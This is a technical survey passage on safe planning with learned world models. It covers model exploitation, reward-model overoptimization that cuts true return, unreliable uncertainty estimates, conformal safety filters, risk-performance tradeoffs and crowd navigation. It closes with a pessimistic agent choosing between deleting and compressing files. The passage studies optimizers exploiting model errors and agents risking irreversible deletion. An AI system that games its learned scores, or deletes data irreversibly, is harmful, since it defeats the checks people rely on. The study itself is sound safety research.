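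The guarantees also require a *calibrated* model, which here means the true dynamics lie inside the set of plausible models everywhere at once. A model that overstates its uncertainty only slows the planner's learning. But if the model is wrong about the clay and has little uncertainty there, the worst plausible case looks harmless and SOOPER's penalty is close to zero. Every safety check then passes, and the planner sends the robot onto the clay.

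## What happens when the uncertainty estimate is wrong?

All these planners rely on an estimate of how wrong their model might be. A designer can check the estimate on held-out data, but because of model exploitation, good average accuracy there is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate for the plans the planner selects.

### Why planners pick overrated plans

Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors tend to cancel across all ten plans, but the highest score is too high by about 1.5 on average. With 100 plans, it is too high by about 2.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *SAFER* applies it to planning with world models and shows that if the model is unbiased for every plan, it overrates the chosen one, on average,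 by at least as much as the planner loses by missing the best one.

A hard constraint doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the robot's planner considers 100 plans that would all take it exactly along the edge of the drop. The predicted distances have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the planner requires 0.47 m, the margin for a 1% risk. Each plan has a 1% chance of appearing to keep that distance, so with independent errors there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. With 1,000 plans it is almost certain. (Similar plans tend to share their errors, which makes the effect smaller in practice.)

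A penalty for uncertainty helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the prediction error is large. Among equally good plans, the planner tends to choose one whose predicted reward is too high and whose estimated uncertainty is too low, because these errors improve its penalized score.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this selection on 112 short robot-arm tasks. Their planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is close to an image of the goal. They executed the plans and measured how well this closeness separates successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a random success scores better than a random failure (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was 0.94 when closeness was computed on real outcomes, but only 0.54 when it was computed on the model's predictions. Within a single task, the predictions ranked a success above a failure only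 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Quadrupling the size of the search improved the predicted outcome on 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. On a block-pushing task, the same increase raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. There the model usually ranked a known solution above every plan the planner had tried, so most failures came from not finding good plans. More search helps as long as the model's errors are small compared with the real differences between plans.

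A reward model's accuracy on held-out data gives little warning that harder search will lower the true return. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave a planner the true simulator and a reward model learned from comparisons of short clips, so any error came from the reward model. Harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward model still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out comparisons correctly. In a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer, hard search with a reward model trained on human comparisons left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the planner's starting policy had opened it ten times out of ten.

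Bakshi and Bose also prove that if the designer knows only the spread of the errors, the best-looking of N plans may be overrated by as much as √(N − 1) standard deviations, which is 9.95 for 100 plans instead of 2.5. The safest remedy they tested measures the errors on the planner's own proposals, using 100 ranked pairs to decide how hard the planner may search. On two arm tasks, this prevented the collapse but kept only 86% to 94% of the starting policy's return, which is slightly worse than not planning.

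The effect varies between planners. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), the gap between predicted and real results nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, as a gradient-based planner refined its plans. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that all the planners it tested overestimated their returns by similar amounts (2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of ten steps). It finds no evidence that combining gradients with random sampling exploits the model's errors more than sampling alone.

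### Comparing uncertainty with the true error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested whether common uncertainty measures rise and fall with the true error. They trained ensembles on recorded data from two simulated robots, a half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper, and compared each measure with the error in the predicted next state.

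In one test, they used other recordings of the same robot, made with different policies. In the other, they looked for model exploitation. They trained policies inside the model without any penalty, picked five whose returns the model greatly overestimated, and replayed each simulated step in the true simulator. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that the measure puts the errors in the right order and 0 means that it is unrelated to them:

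| Uncertainty measure | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest scatter that any member reports (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the pooled predictions | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
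| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three measures do fairly well, though MOPO's result may not carry over to a real robot. The simulators are deterministic, so any scatter an ensemble member predicts reflects the model's own error. On gravel, the scatter would also include real wheel slip.

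On the half-cheetah, all three measures were clearly less reliable for the exploiting policies, which are the ones a penalty is supposed to catch. The best measure fell from 0.82 to 0.61. On the hopper there was little or no drop, so exploitation doesn't always make the estimate much less reliable.

Lu and colleagues also used the measures as alarms for unusually large errors. For the worst 1% of errors, the pooled standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of 0.25, meaning that about three in four alarms were false, averaged over possible thresholds. The measures were worse at detecting states far from the training data than at detecting wrong predictions, and were sometimes low far from the data. A model can predict accurately there, so a low value isn't always a fault.

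A recent study of a much larger model found correlations at the upper end of this range. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from reality, and they distinguish three kinds:

- The model redraws an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, such as a new maze with the walls of an old one.
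- The model ignores the action and predicts much the same future whatever the robot does.
- A long rollout includes an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and back. The second measures how much a prediction shifts while the model refines it, and the third measures how much predictions differ across random seeds. Fast-moving scenes raise all three, so they divide each signal by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout error.

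Hallucinations were most common where data were sparse. Hansen and Wang therefore collected 50 new trajectories for each of ten unfamiliar tasks, choosing actions for which the first signal was high. After training on these data, the planner's average score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 after training on human play. But the correlation of 0.80 comes from recorded sequences of the training tasks, not from plans a planner had selected, so it corresponds to the easier of Lu and colleagues' two tests.

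### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

In latent world models, the estimated uncertainty can fall during a rollout while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state-space model, the latent world model used by the popular Dreamer family of algorithms. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks and measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five networks that predict the next latent state.

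For each trained model, Berger and colleagues chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and simulated ten rollouts of 50 steps from each. They used an extra decoder to convert the latent states into body positions, then ran the same actions in the true simulator and compared the positions.

The position error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement within the ensemble stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it began high but soon fell to the same low level. By then, disagreement was no longer a way to tell a rollout that had gone badly wrong from an ordinary one.

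Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a region of latent states towards which rollouts drift. The model has learned transitions between states that are common in its data, so its predictions tend to return to those states even if the real robot wouldn't. If a rollout starts with the robot's camera showing wet clay, the model might be predicting a drive on dry concrete after a few steps, and the ensemble members would agree because they all have plenty of data about concrete. In their comparison, a model that works directly with positions and speeds had unstable rollouts from unfamiliar states, but its uncertainty stayed high.

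The drift also affects predicted rewards. In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per trained model, the world model systematically overestimated the reward, but its predictions were accurate when it received a new image at every step. A likely reason for the overestimates is that a trained policy collects much of its data while performing well, so the familiar states are also the ones with high reward. The attractor therefore makes a bad plan look both safe and rewarding.

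The evidence that the error grows is stronger than the evidence for why. Berger and colleagues inferred the attractor partly from two-dimensional pictures of the latent states, and they describe that part as qualitative. The decoder also adds some error. The pattern is a reason for designers to check the highest disagreement along a rollout instead of the average or the final value. A filter like UNISafe, which rejects a plan at the first step above its threshold, could still detect when a rollout enters unfamiliar states. A penalty summed over the rollout would come from only the first few steps.

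### When familiar ground behaves differently

An ensemble can miss even the first wrong step if the world has changed in a way that its input doesn't show. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the output of a fixed, pretrained image encoder. In their simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and changed the simulation partway through a run. The table compares each changed run with an identical one without the change:

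| Change | True position error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction between robot and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | no physical change | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. Changing the lighting raised disagreement more than any other change tested, although it had no effect on the block's movement.

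Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the predictor making little use of the block's motion. Its input is the last three images, which together show how fast the block is sliding. They replaced the two older images with copies of the newest one, which removes all information about motion, and the error barely changed, even on the slippery floor. In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only when pushed, so learning to use the block's motion would not have made the predictor more accurate during training. A larger ensemble trained on the same data would probably have the same problem.

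Disagreement was useful within the training conditions, where its rank correlation with the true error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, falling to 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement kept growing during these rollouts, so the attractor effect did not appear in this type of model. The study covers a single task, and its three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training doesn't explain that result.

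The robot beside the drop may therefore detect the risk from wet clay, but not from clear ice. Clay looks unlike anything in the data, so the ensemble's members may disagree about its grip, but clear ice on concrete looks like concrete, so they all predict the grip of concrete.

Cao and Bansal trained a world model of a simulated car on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Maps of the score over many positions and headings showed no visible difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

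The filter by Huriot and colleagues also failed to prevent a collision. It adjusts its threshold according to how consistent its safety values are from one step to the next. But it had learned those values from the wrong world model, and they stayed consistent for several steps after the car entered the zone.

### Measuring the error after each step

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the world model's prediction error, which the robot can measure. At every step, the model predicts the next latent state. When the next camera image arrives, the encoder infers the actual latent state, and the error is the distance between the two. In the car test, this error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone.

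The filter uses past errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent state. It searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value and switches to the fallback policy if that value is too low. When errors are small, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the radius grew, the worst case became unsafe, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

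The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose distribution changes over time. Split conformal prediction takes a fixed quantile of held-out errors. The adaptive version changes the quantile after each observation. If a is the current level, the radius is the quantile of past errors that a fraction a of them exceed. The update is

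new a = a + step size × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. A miss therefore lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss and four hits cancel out, so the miss rate settles at 20%.

Suppose the robot has driven 200 steps on dry concrete with small errors, and the level is 0.20. It then reaches clear ice, where every error is large:

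| Steps on the ice | Level | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80th percentile of past errors |
| 1 | 0.16 | 84th percentile |
| 2 | 0.12 | 88th percentile |
| 3 | 0.08 | 92nd percentile |
| 4 | 0.04 | 96th percentile |
| 5 | 0.00 | unlimited |

Until the fifth miss, the small errors on concrete still determine the radius, because the few large errors lie above even the 96th percentile. The filter reacts faster when its record of errors is short, as it was in the car test, where the slip began at step 10. The filter also starts every run with its largest radius.

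Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value calibrated on earlier trajectories. Without a cap, the worst case could include latent states that correspond to no physical state, and the filter would reject almost every action.

A larger step size would speed up the reaction but make the radius less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a step of only 0.005 in their experiments, which included forecasts of stock-market volatility. Their method stayed close to its intended coverage through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed quantile did not.

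### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe, Huriot and colleagues' filter, and Nakamura and colleagues' original latent filter, which has no defence against model error. In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, they trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. With only the model's natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others.

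When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than two of the three other filters. The third, UNISafe, failed least but often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the policy that performs the task had never learned to resume after an intervention. They point out that a failure, unlike an unfinished task, is irreversible. By that standard, UNISafe's stalling would be the better outcome for a robot that can safely stand still beside a drop.

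On hardware, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded motions, 20 that had failed and 20 that had succeeded, in each of three conditions. With four filters, this made 480 runs:

| Condition | Failed motions that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | All four filters rescued a significant number |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many, the other two few |
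| Camera images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued many, the best rival half as many |

UNISafe flagged the forceful throw as an unfamiliar action. The old images looked normal, so its ensemble members made similar predictions even though those predictions were wrong. These results fit Khan and Šiljak's experiment, where disagreement rose for unusual inputs but not for changes that the inputs didn't reveal. The replays don't test stalling because the recorded motions did not respond to the filter.

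A filter could use both the ensemble's disagreement, which is available before the robot acts, and measured error, which also covers changes the ensemble can't detect. None of these experiments tests the combination. Cao and Bansal's method took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for the arm's 15 steps per second.

### The first error still counts

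The faster the robot moves, the farther it travels before such a filter reacts. In the ice example, a robot that drives at 1 m/s and checks its predictions 15 times per second travels 33 cm before the radius opens fully, and then it still has to stop on ice. At 0.2 m/s it would travel 7 cm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that detecting an anomaly is ineffective if the response comes too late for safe intervention.

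The coverage guarantee doesn't help at the moment the estimate is wrong, because it only limits the miss rate over many steps. Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever the data look like. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the miss rate over T steps is within 17/T of the 20% target, so over 100 steps it could be as high as 37%. The cap on the radius weakens the guarantee further. In the simulated task, the theorem allows misses on up to 47 of 100 steps, and that bound holds for only 95% of trajectories.

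The guarantee doesn't limit when the misses occur. On concrete, the robot had about 40 misses in 200 steps, all harmless because the errors were small. If it then had five more on the ice and went over the edge on the fifth, the miss rate would still be 22%, close to the target.

The filter can fail even when the true state lies within the radius. It uses the worst state in that radius, but it scores each state with a safety value learned in the same faulty world model. If that value is too high for every state within the radius, the filter will allow a dangerous action. Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration ones, and they note that the filter's recovery manoeuvres can break this assumption.

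Measured error also depends on what the robot can sense. If its encoder discards the detail that distinguishes a firm grip from a slipping one, the predicted and inferred latent states may match while the robot slides. Predicting additional measurements can help. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes FAWAM, a system that predicts the forces on a robot's hand, so that contact errors invisible in the images still show up as prediction errors. The robot on the path could use wheel speed in the same way, since a wheel that spins faster than the robot moves is slipping. The designer would still have to limit the robot's speed near the drop so that it can survive the first slip.

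## How much task performance does a safety margin cost?

Driving slowly near the drop lets the robot survive its first slip, but it makes every drive take longer. A wider margin also adds time, and a very wide one leaves no route. The loss in performance depends largely on the shape of the prediction error distribution and on where the planner takes the risk it is allowed.

### The frontier and its slope

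The *risk-performance frontier* plots the best performance a planner can achieve at each risk limit. If a plan falls short of the frontier, another plan performs better at the same risk or achieves the same performance at lower risk. Loosening the limit never lowers the best performance, because every plan the stricter limit allowed is still allowed. Ono and Williams (2008) prove this in *Iterative Risk Allocation* for planners with normally distributed errors. They also prove that the gains diminish as the limit loosens if the dynamics are linear, the objective is convex and the limit is at most 50%.

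The slope of the frontier is the amount of performance that one more unit of permitted risk would buy. It equals the Lagrange multiplier on the risk constraint, the adjustable price of an earlier section. For a single margin it is a product:

slope = time saved per metre of margin × metres of margin saved per unit of risk

With normal errors the second factor is σ/φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the margin.

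Suppose the robot passes the drop in a single step of each drive, σ is 0.2 m, and every 10 cm of margin adds 1 s. At a 1% limit, σ/φ(z) is 7.5 m, so the slope is 75 s per unit of probability. Over many drives, loosening the limit slightly would save a total of 75 s of driving for each additional fall. A designer who would give up more than 75 s to prevent a fall should therefore choose a stricter limit.

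| Permitted risk | Margin with normal errors (m) | Driving time saved per additional fall | Margin with heavy-tailed errors (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 11 s | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.47 | 75 s | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.62 | 10 min | 1.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.74 | 84 min | 2.56 |
| 0.001% | 0.85 | 12 h | 5.53 |

When errors are normally distributed, a stricter risk limit adds little time. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% adds 1.5 s to a drive, cutting it to 0.01% adds another 1.3 s, and cutting it to 0.001% adds another 1.1 s. If wrecking the robot is as bad as losing a day of driving, even the 0.001% limit is too loose.

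The last column uses errors with the same standard deviation but a heavier tail (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). With these errors, each tenfold cut in the limit more than doubles the margin, and at a 0.1% limit the margin is already wider than the path. At 10% the heavy-tailed margin is the smaller of the two, so a designer who checks only the common errors won't notice the problem.

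Learned models can easily produce such errors. Suppose the robot drives on concrete with a σ of 0.05 m in 99 out of 100 drives, and on clear ice with a σ of 0.5 m in the other. A margin of 0.13 m is enough for a 1% limit, because the planner can nearly ignore the ice. A 0.1% limit requires 0.64 m, about five times as much, and the robot has to keep that distance on concrete too, since its model can't tell the two surfaces apart.

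### The freezing robot problem

A planner's uncertainty about where people will be grows the further ahead it predicts. Suppose a robot with a radius of 0.35 m wants to pass between two pedestrians who walk 3 m apart, each with a radius of 0.25 m. It must keep 0.6 m from the centre of each, plus 2.33σ for a 1% risk, where σ is the standard deviation of the pedestrian's predicted position. If σ grows by 0.2 m per second, the planner treats the gap as too narrow beyond about 1.9 s ahead. With enough people around, it finds no path that meets the safety margin.

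Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, named this the "freezing robot" problem: once the environment is complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. They concluded that predictive uncertainty contributes little to the problem. If people stand 1 m apart and the robot needs 1.2 m between their centres, it has no path through people who ignore it, even with a perfect forecast of their movements. Pedestrians get through such crowds because others make room for them. On this view, the mistake is to plan as if people will move the same way whatever the robot does.

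Their remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. The method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every moment:

1 − α exp(−d/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how far the effect reaches, and α sets its strength. With α = 0.99, a combination in which two paths meet keeps only 1% of its weight at that moment, while one whose paths are far apart keeps nearly all of its weight. In the most likely combination, everyone gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, observes the crowd and repeats the calculation.

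In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested cooperative planning on a robot crossing 6 m of a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 completed runs over about three months. A cooperative planner that also allowed for people's several possible destinations did about as well as human operators at densities near one person per square metre. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this one. A widely used reactive planner, which responds only to the present situation, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

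The experiment also shows that cooperation depends on people noticing the robot. Diners hardly noticed the first version, especially in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers gave it a torso-like shape, a face and a sun hat. A planner that relies on people stepping aside can cause a collision if they haven't seen the robot. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot during every run, which probably influenced the crowd.

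### Crowd navigation in 2025 and 2026

Freezing remains a problem. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes planning against worst-case bounds on people's motion as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. Much recent work keeps the forecast separate from the robot's plan and tries to reduce how much the resulting caution hurts task performance.

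Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, surround each predicted position with a circle whose radius adapts to recent forecast errors. Their policy has a budget for intruding into these circles, so it learns from near misses instead of waiting for collisions. They compared it in simulation with a policy that has the same network but neither the uncertainty estimates nor the budget:

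| Crowd | Collisions without caution | Collisions with caution | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3% | 2.9% | 36% |
| Different model of walking | 4.3% | 1.0% | 47% |
| One person in five may move at up to 2 m/s | 25.8% | 12.8% | 38% |
| People walking in groups | 28.9% | 5.7% | 36% |

In three of the four crowds, the safety margin adds almost the same amount of time, but the number of collisions it prevents ranges from 4 to 23 per hundred runs. A designer who measured this tradeoff only under training conditions would have underestimated the margin's benefit.

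Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use what they call relax-then-verify. The planner first treats the uncertainty regions as soft constraints, so it always finds a plan. A separate check then tests the whole plan against the same regions as a strict condition. If the plan fails, the robot looks for a slower, turning or braking manoeuvre that passes, and if none does, it brakes anyway and records that nothing passed the check. In simulations with eight pedestrians, the alternatives compared as follows:

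| Planner | Time to goal (s) | Average closest distance to a person (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Very high penalties, close to a hard constraint | 46.8 | 0.65 |
| Soft constraints only | 26.8 | 0.52 |
| Soft constraints, then the check | 28.8 | 0.56 |

The check adds about half a second per centimetre of clearance gained. Moving from there to near-hard constraints adds 2 s for each further centimetre. The distances are rough, since their standard deviation under near-hard constraints was 0.28 m, but the difference in time is large.

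The safety guarantee weakens as the crowd gets harder to navigate. It bounds the share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone, but the bound includes every step on which no manoeuvre passed the check or the robot lost track of a person. It therefore guarantees almost nothing when the robot can rarely find a manoeuvre that passes.

Other work changes what the uncertainty measures or the shape of the margin. *Don't Risk It!* (2026) trains its estimates on whether a candidate path turns out safe, instead of on how well the model predicts the whole scene, and reports fewer collisions and less freezing. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces circular margins with elliptical ones. If a forecast can be off by 0.6 m along a person's direction of travel but only 0.2 m sideways, a circle blocks 1.1 m² of floor and an ellipse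 blocks 0.4 m².

None of these results refutes Trautman and Krause. Guo and colleagues simulated at most 12 people in 100 m², and Yao and colleagues 20 in 144 m². Both densities are under 0.15 people per square metre, far below the cafeteria's peak. At such densities there is usually a gap, and good calibration helps the robot find it, but in a packed crowd the robot still needs people to make room.

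### Spending risk where it helps most

A limit on the risk of a whole drive doesn't specify how to divide that risk among the steps. Dividing it equally is simple but wasteful. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2008), Ono and Williams give the example of a racing driver who passes close to the wall in a corner, where doing so shortens the route, but stays well away from it on the straight, where being close gains nothing. They call this way of dividing risk *risk allocation*.

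Suppose the robot's drive has two risky steps, one at a bend and one on a straight, with σ = 0.2 m and a total risk limit of 1%. A metre of margin adds 40 s to the drive at the bend, where the robot has to slow down, and 4 s on the straight.

| Division of the 1% | Margin at the bend (m) | Margin on the straight (m) | Time lost (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 0.5% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 22.7 |
| 0.93% at the bend, 0.07% on the straight | 0.47 | 0.64 | 21.4 |

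The second division is the best because the slopes are equal. A little more risk would save the same time at either step, so moving risk between them would not save any more time. The saving is only 1.3 s, but it grows with the number of steps. If only one step in ten affects the time, an equal division gives that step a margin of 0.62 m. The best division gives it almost all of the 1% risk, which reduces its margin to 0.47 m.

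Ono and Williams use iteration to find a good division of the allowed risk among the plan's steps. Their algorithm starts with equal shares and computes a plan. It then moves some of the unused risk from steps where the plan stays clear of the safety margin to steps where the plan is right at the margin, and plans again. No round makes the plan worse, but the algorithm can stop before it reaches the best division.

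They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the seafloor, with at most a 5% risk of hitting it over 20 steps:

| Method | Average height score (lower is better) | Actual risk | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older conservative bound | 99.3 | below 0.001% | 1.9 |
| Risk allocation | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 |
| Random sampling with 20 samples | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481 |

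The conservative method used less than 1/5,000 of the permitted risk and flew almost twice as high as necessary. Sampling did slightly better than risk allocation, but only by exceeding the risk limit. On 237 random problems of another kind, risk allocation reduced the average cost from 0.350 to 0.091. Both gains come partly from replacing a very loose bound on the total risk, so they overstate the benefit of moving risk between steps.

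### Protecting against a few errors at a time

A robust constraint assumes that every error takes its worst value at once. In 2004 Bertsimas and Sim proposed protecting against only a chosen number Γ of simultaneous worst-case errors. They called the performance lost to protection the *price of robustness*. For the robot whose feedback halves each deviation, errors of up to 0.3 m at every step require a margin of 0.6 m. If at most two errors reach their maximum and the rest are zero, 0.45 m is enough.

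Their main example is a cargo problem. A planner chooses among 200 items to maximise the value of a load with a weight limit of 4,000, and each item's weight may be off by up to 10%:

| Worst-case errors covered (Γ) | Value of the load | Loss | Bound on the chance of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | 0% | no useful bound |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% | 0.57% |
| 59.4 | 5,456 | 2.4% | 0.002% |
| All | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0% |

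Most of the value lost to full protection adds almost no safety, because giving up the last three percentage points removes a risk of only 1 in 50,000. Accepting that risk avoids most of the loss because errors cancel out, which requires many independent errors. In a second example, where no constraint had more than 29 uncertain numbers, full protection reduced value by 7.1%, and accepting a 2.3% risk of violation still reduced it by 6.9%.

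A learned model's errors may not be independent. Its errors on clay, for example, may all have the same cause. Bertsimas and Sim handle related errors by counting their causes instead of the errors. If there is only one cause, the errors don't cancel out, so the robot needs full protection and must accept the loss of task performance that comes with it.

### Learning the margin from its cost

The examples so far assume that the designer knows the error distribution. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the margin according to how much it reduces performance in operation. The paper's example is a simulated bioreactor that produces an antibody. The manufacturer has to reject the product if less than 35% of it carries a certain sugar pattern, but production is most profitable at exactly 35%.

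A safety filter keeps a margin θ from a limit of 1.67 on the cells' sugar consumption. In an introductory test, the average economic loss was 1.43 without the filter, 1.06 with the filter and no margin, and 1.28 with a margin of 0.1. The 0.1 margin prevented every violation, but its average loss was higher than with no margin because production stayed too far from its best operating point.

To find a better value, the algorithm runs the process with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller margin, averages the loss over 48 measurements for each, and moves towards the margin with the lower loss. Each comparison takes eight hours of simulated production. In the full case study, the margin settled at 0.026 within a few rounds, and the loss was 0.53, compared with 1.34 without the filter. The researchers then reduced the disturbances by 30%. A monitor detected that the average loss had changed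 by more than 10% and restarted the search, which found a margin of 0.021 with a loss of 0.38.

This method needs no model of the errors, but it has to learn from violations. The manufacturer can tolerate a few rejected batches. The robot beside the drop can't risk a fall, so it would again have to learn from near misses, and these could be poor predictors of falls if the errors are heavy-tailed.

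### When caution pays for itself

Too small a margin also reduces performance, because a robot that falls doesn't reach its goal. Suppose arriving is worth 60 s of driving time, a fall is worth nothing, and each metre of margin still loses the robot 10 s. With no margin, the robot falls in half of its drives and scores 30 s on average. The best margin is 0.45 m, which scores 54.8 s with a fall risk of 1.3%. So even a planner that only maximizes this average, with no separate penalty for falling, would keep almost half a metre from the edge. Widening the margin to 0.62 m cuts the risk to 0.1% and lowers the average by only a second.

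Experiments show the same effect. The cautious policy of Yao and colleagues reached its goal in 96.9% of runs in the training crowd, versus 92.7% for the version without caution. In the 2026 study of conformal tightening, plans with a margin succeeded more often than plans without one. Up to a point, safety and task success improve together, although the robot may take longer to arrive.

Past that point, the planner increasingly stops or turns back, and the consequences depend on whether stopping is safe. A car that halts on a motorway, for example, may cause the accident that the stop was meant to prevent. If each emergency stop carries a 0.5% risk of a collision from behind, a planner that makes three stops to avoid a single 1% risk raises the total risk from 1% to about 1.5%. The risk limit therefore has to include the harm that stopping can cause. Guo and colleagues do this by checking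 the braking manoeuvre in the same way as any other plan, since a pedestrian can walk into a robot that is slowing down.

### Failures, unfinished runs and lost time

A fall may destroy the robot, an unfinished drive wastes a trip, and a slow one wastes a few seconds. How bad each is depends on the job, so the designer should decide how much weight to give each one, but combining them into one score sets those weights in advance. For example, UNISafe had a low failure rate, but 28% of its runs were unfinished under one of the policies tested.

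Reporting only one of the three measures can reverse a ranking. In the crowd with a different model of walking, Yao and colleagues tested social force, a classic rule that treats people as repelling the robot. It collided in 6.7% of runs, less often than two earlier learned methods, which collided in 8.7% and 7.5%. But it ran out of time in 81% of runs and reached the goal in only 12%, while the learned methods succeeded in more than 90%. Among people walking in groups, social force had the shortest average time but collided in 97% of runs.

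Papers also define success differently. Yao and colleagues count each run as a success, a collision or a timeout, so the three rates add up to 100%. Guo and colleagues count a run as a success if the robot reaches its goal in time, even if it came close enough to someone on the way to count as a collision. In one of their tests, a planner has a success rate of 100% and a collision rate of 20%.

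## Can pessimism make a general-purpose agent safe?

A robot's designer can specify a fall as the harm to avoid and set a limit on its probability. But an agent that manages a company's computer systems could do harm in more ways than anyone can list, and it may not know which outcomes count as harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that aims to avoid disasters its designers never described. The agent considers several plausible models of the whole world and plans for the worst of them.

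### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, so the set grows with β. It then uses robust planning, following the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set.

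Suppose the agent has to free up storage space, and three models remain. Rewards run from 0 to 1:

| Plan | Nobody needs the old files (80%) | Staff need some of them (17%) | The duplicates are the only working copies (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all old files | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Delete duplicates | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Compress files, as the administrator does | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.5, the agent considers only the first model and deletes all the old files. With β = 0.9, it also considers the second model. The worst-case rewards for the three options are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so it chooses the second option and deletes the duplicates. With β = 0.98, it considers all three models and compresses the files. An agent that maximised average reward would delete all the old files.

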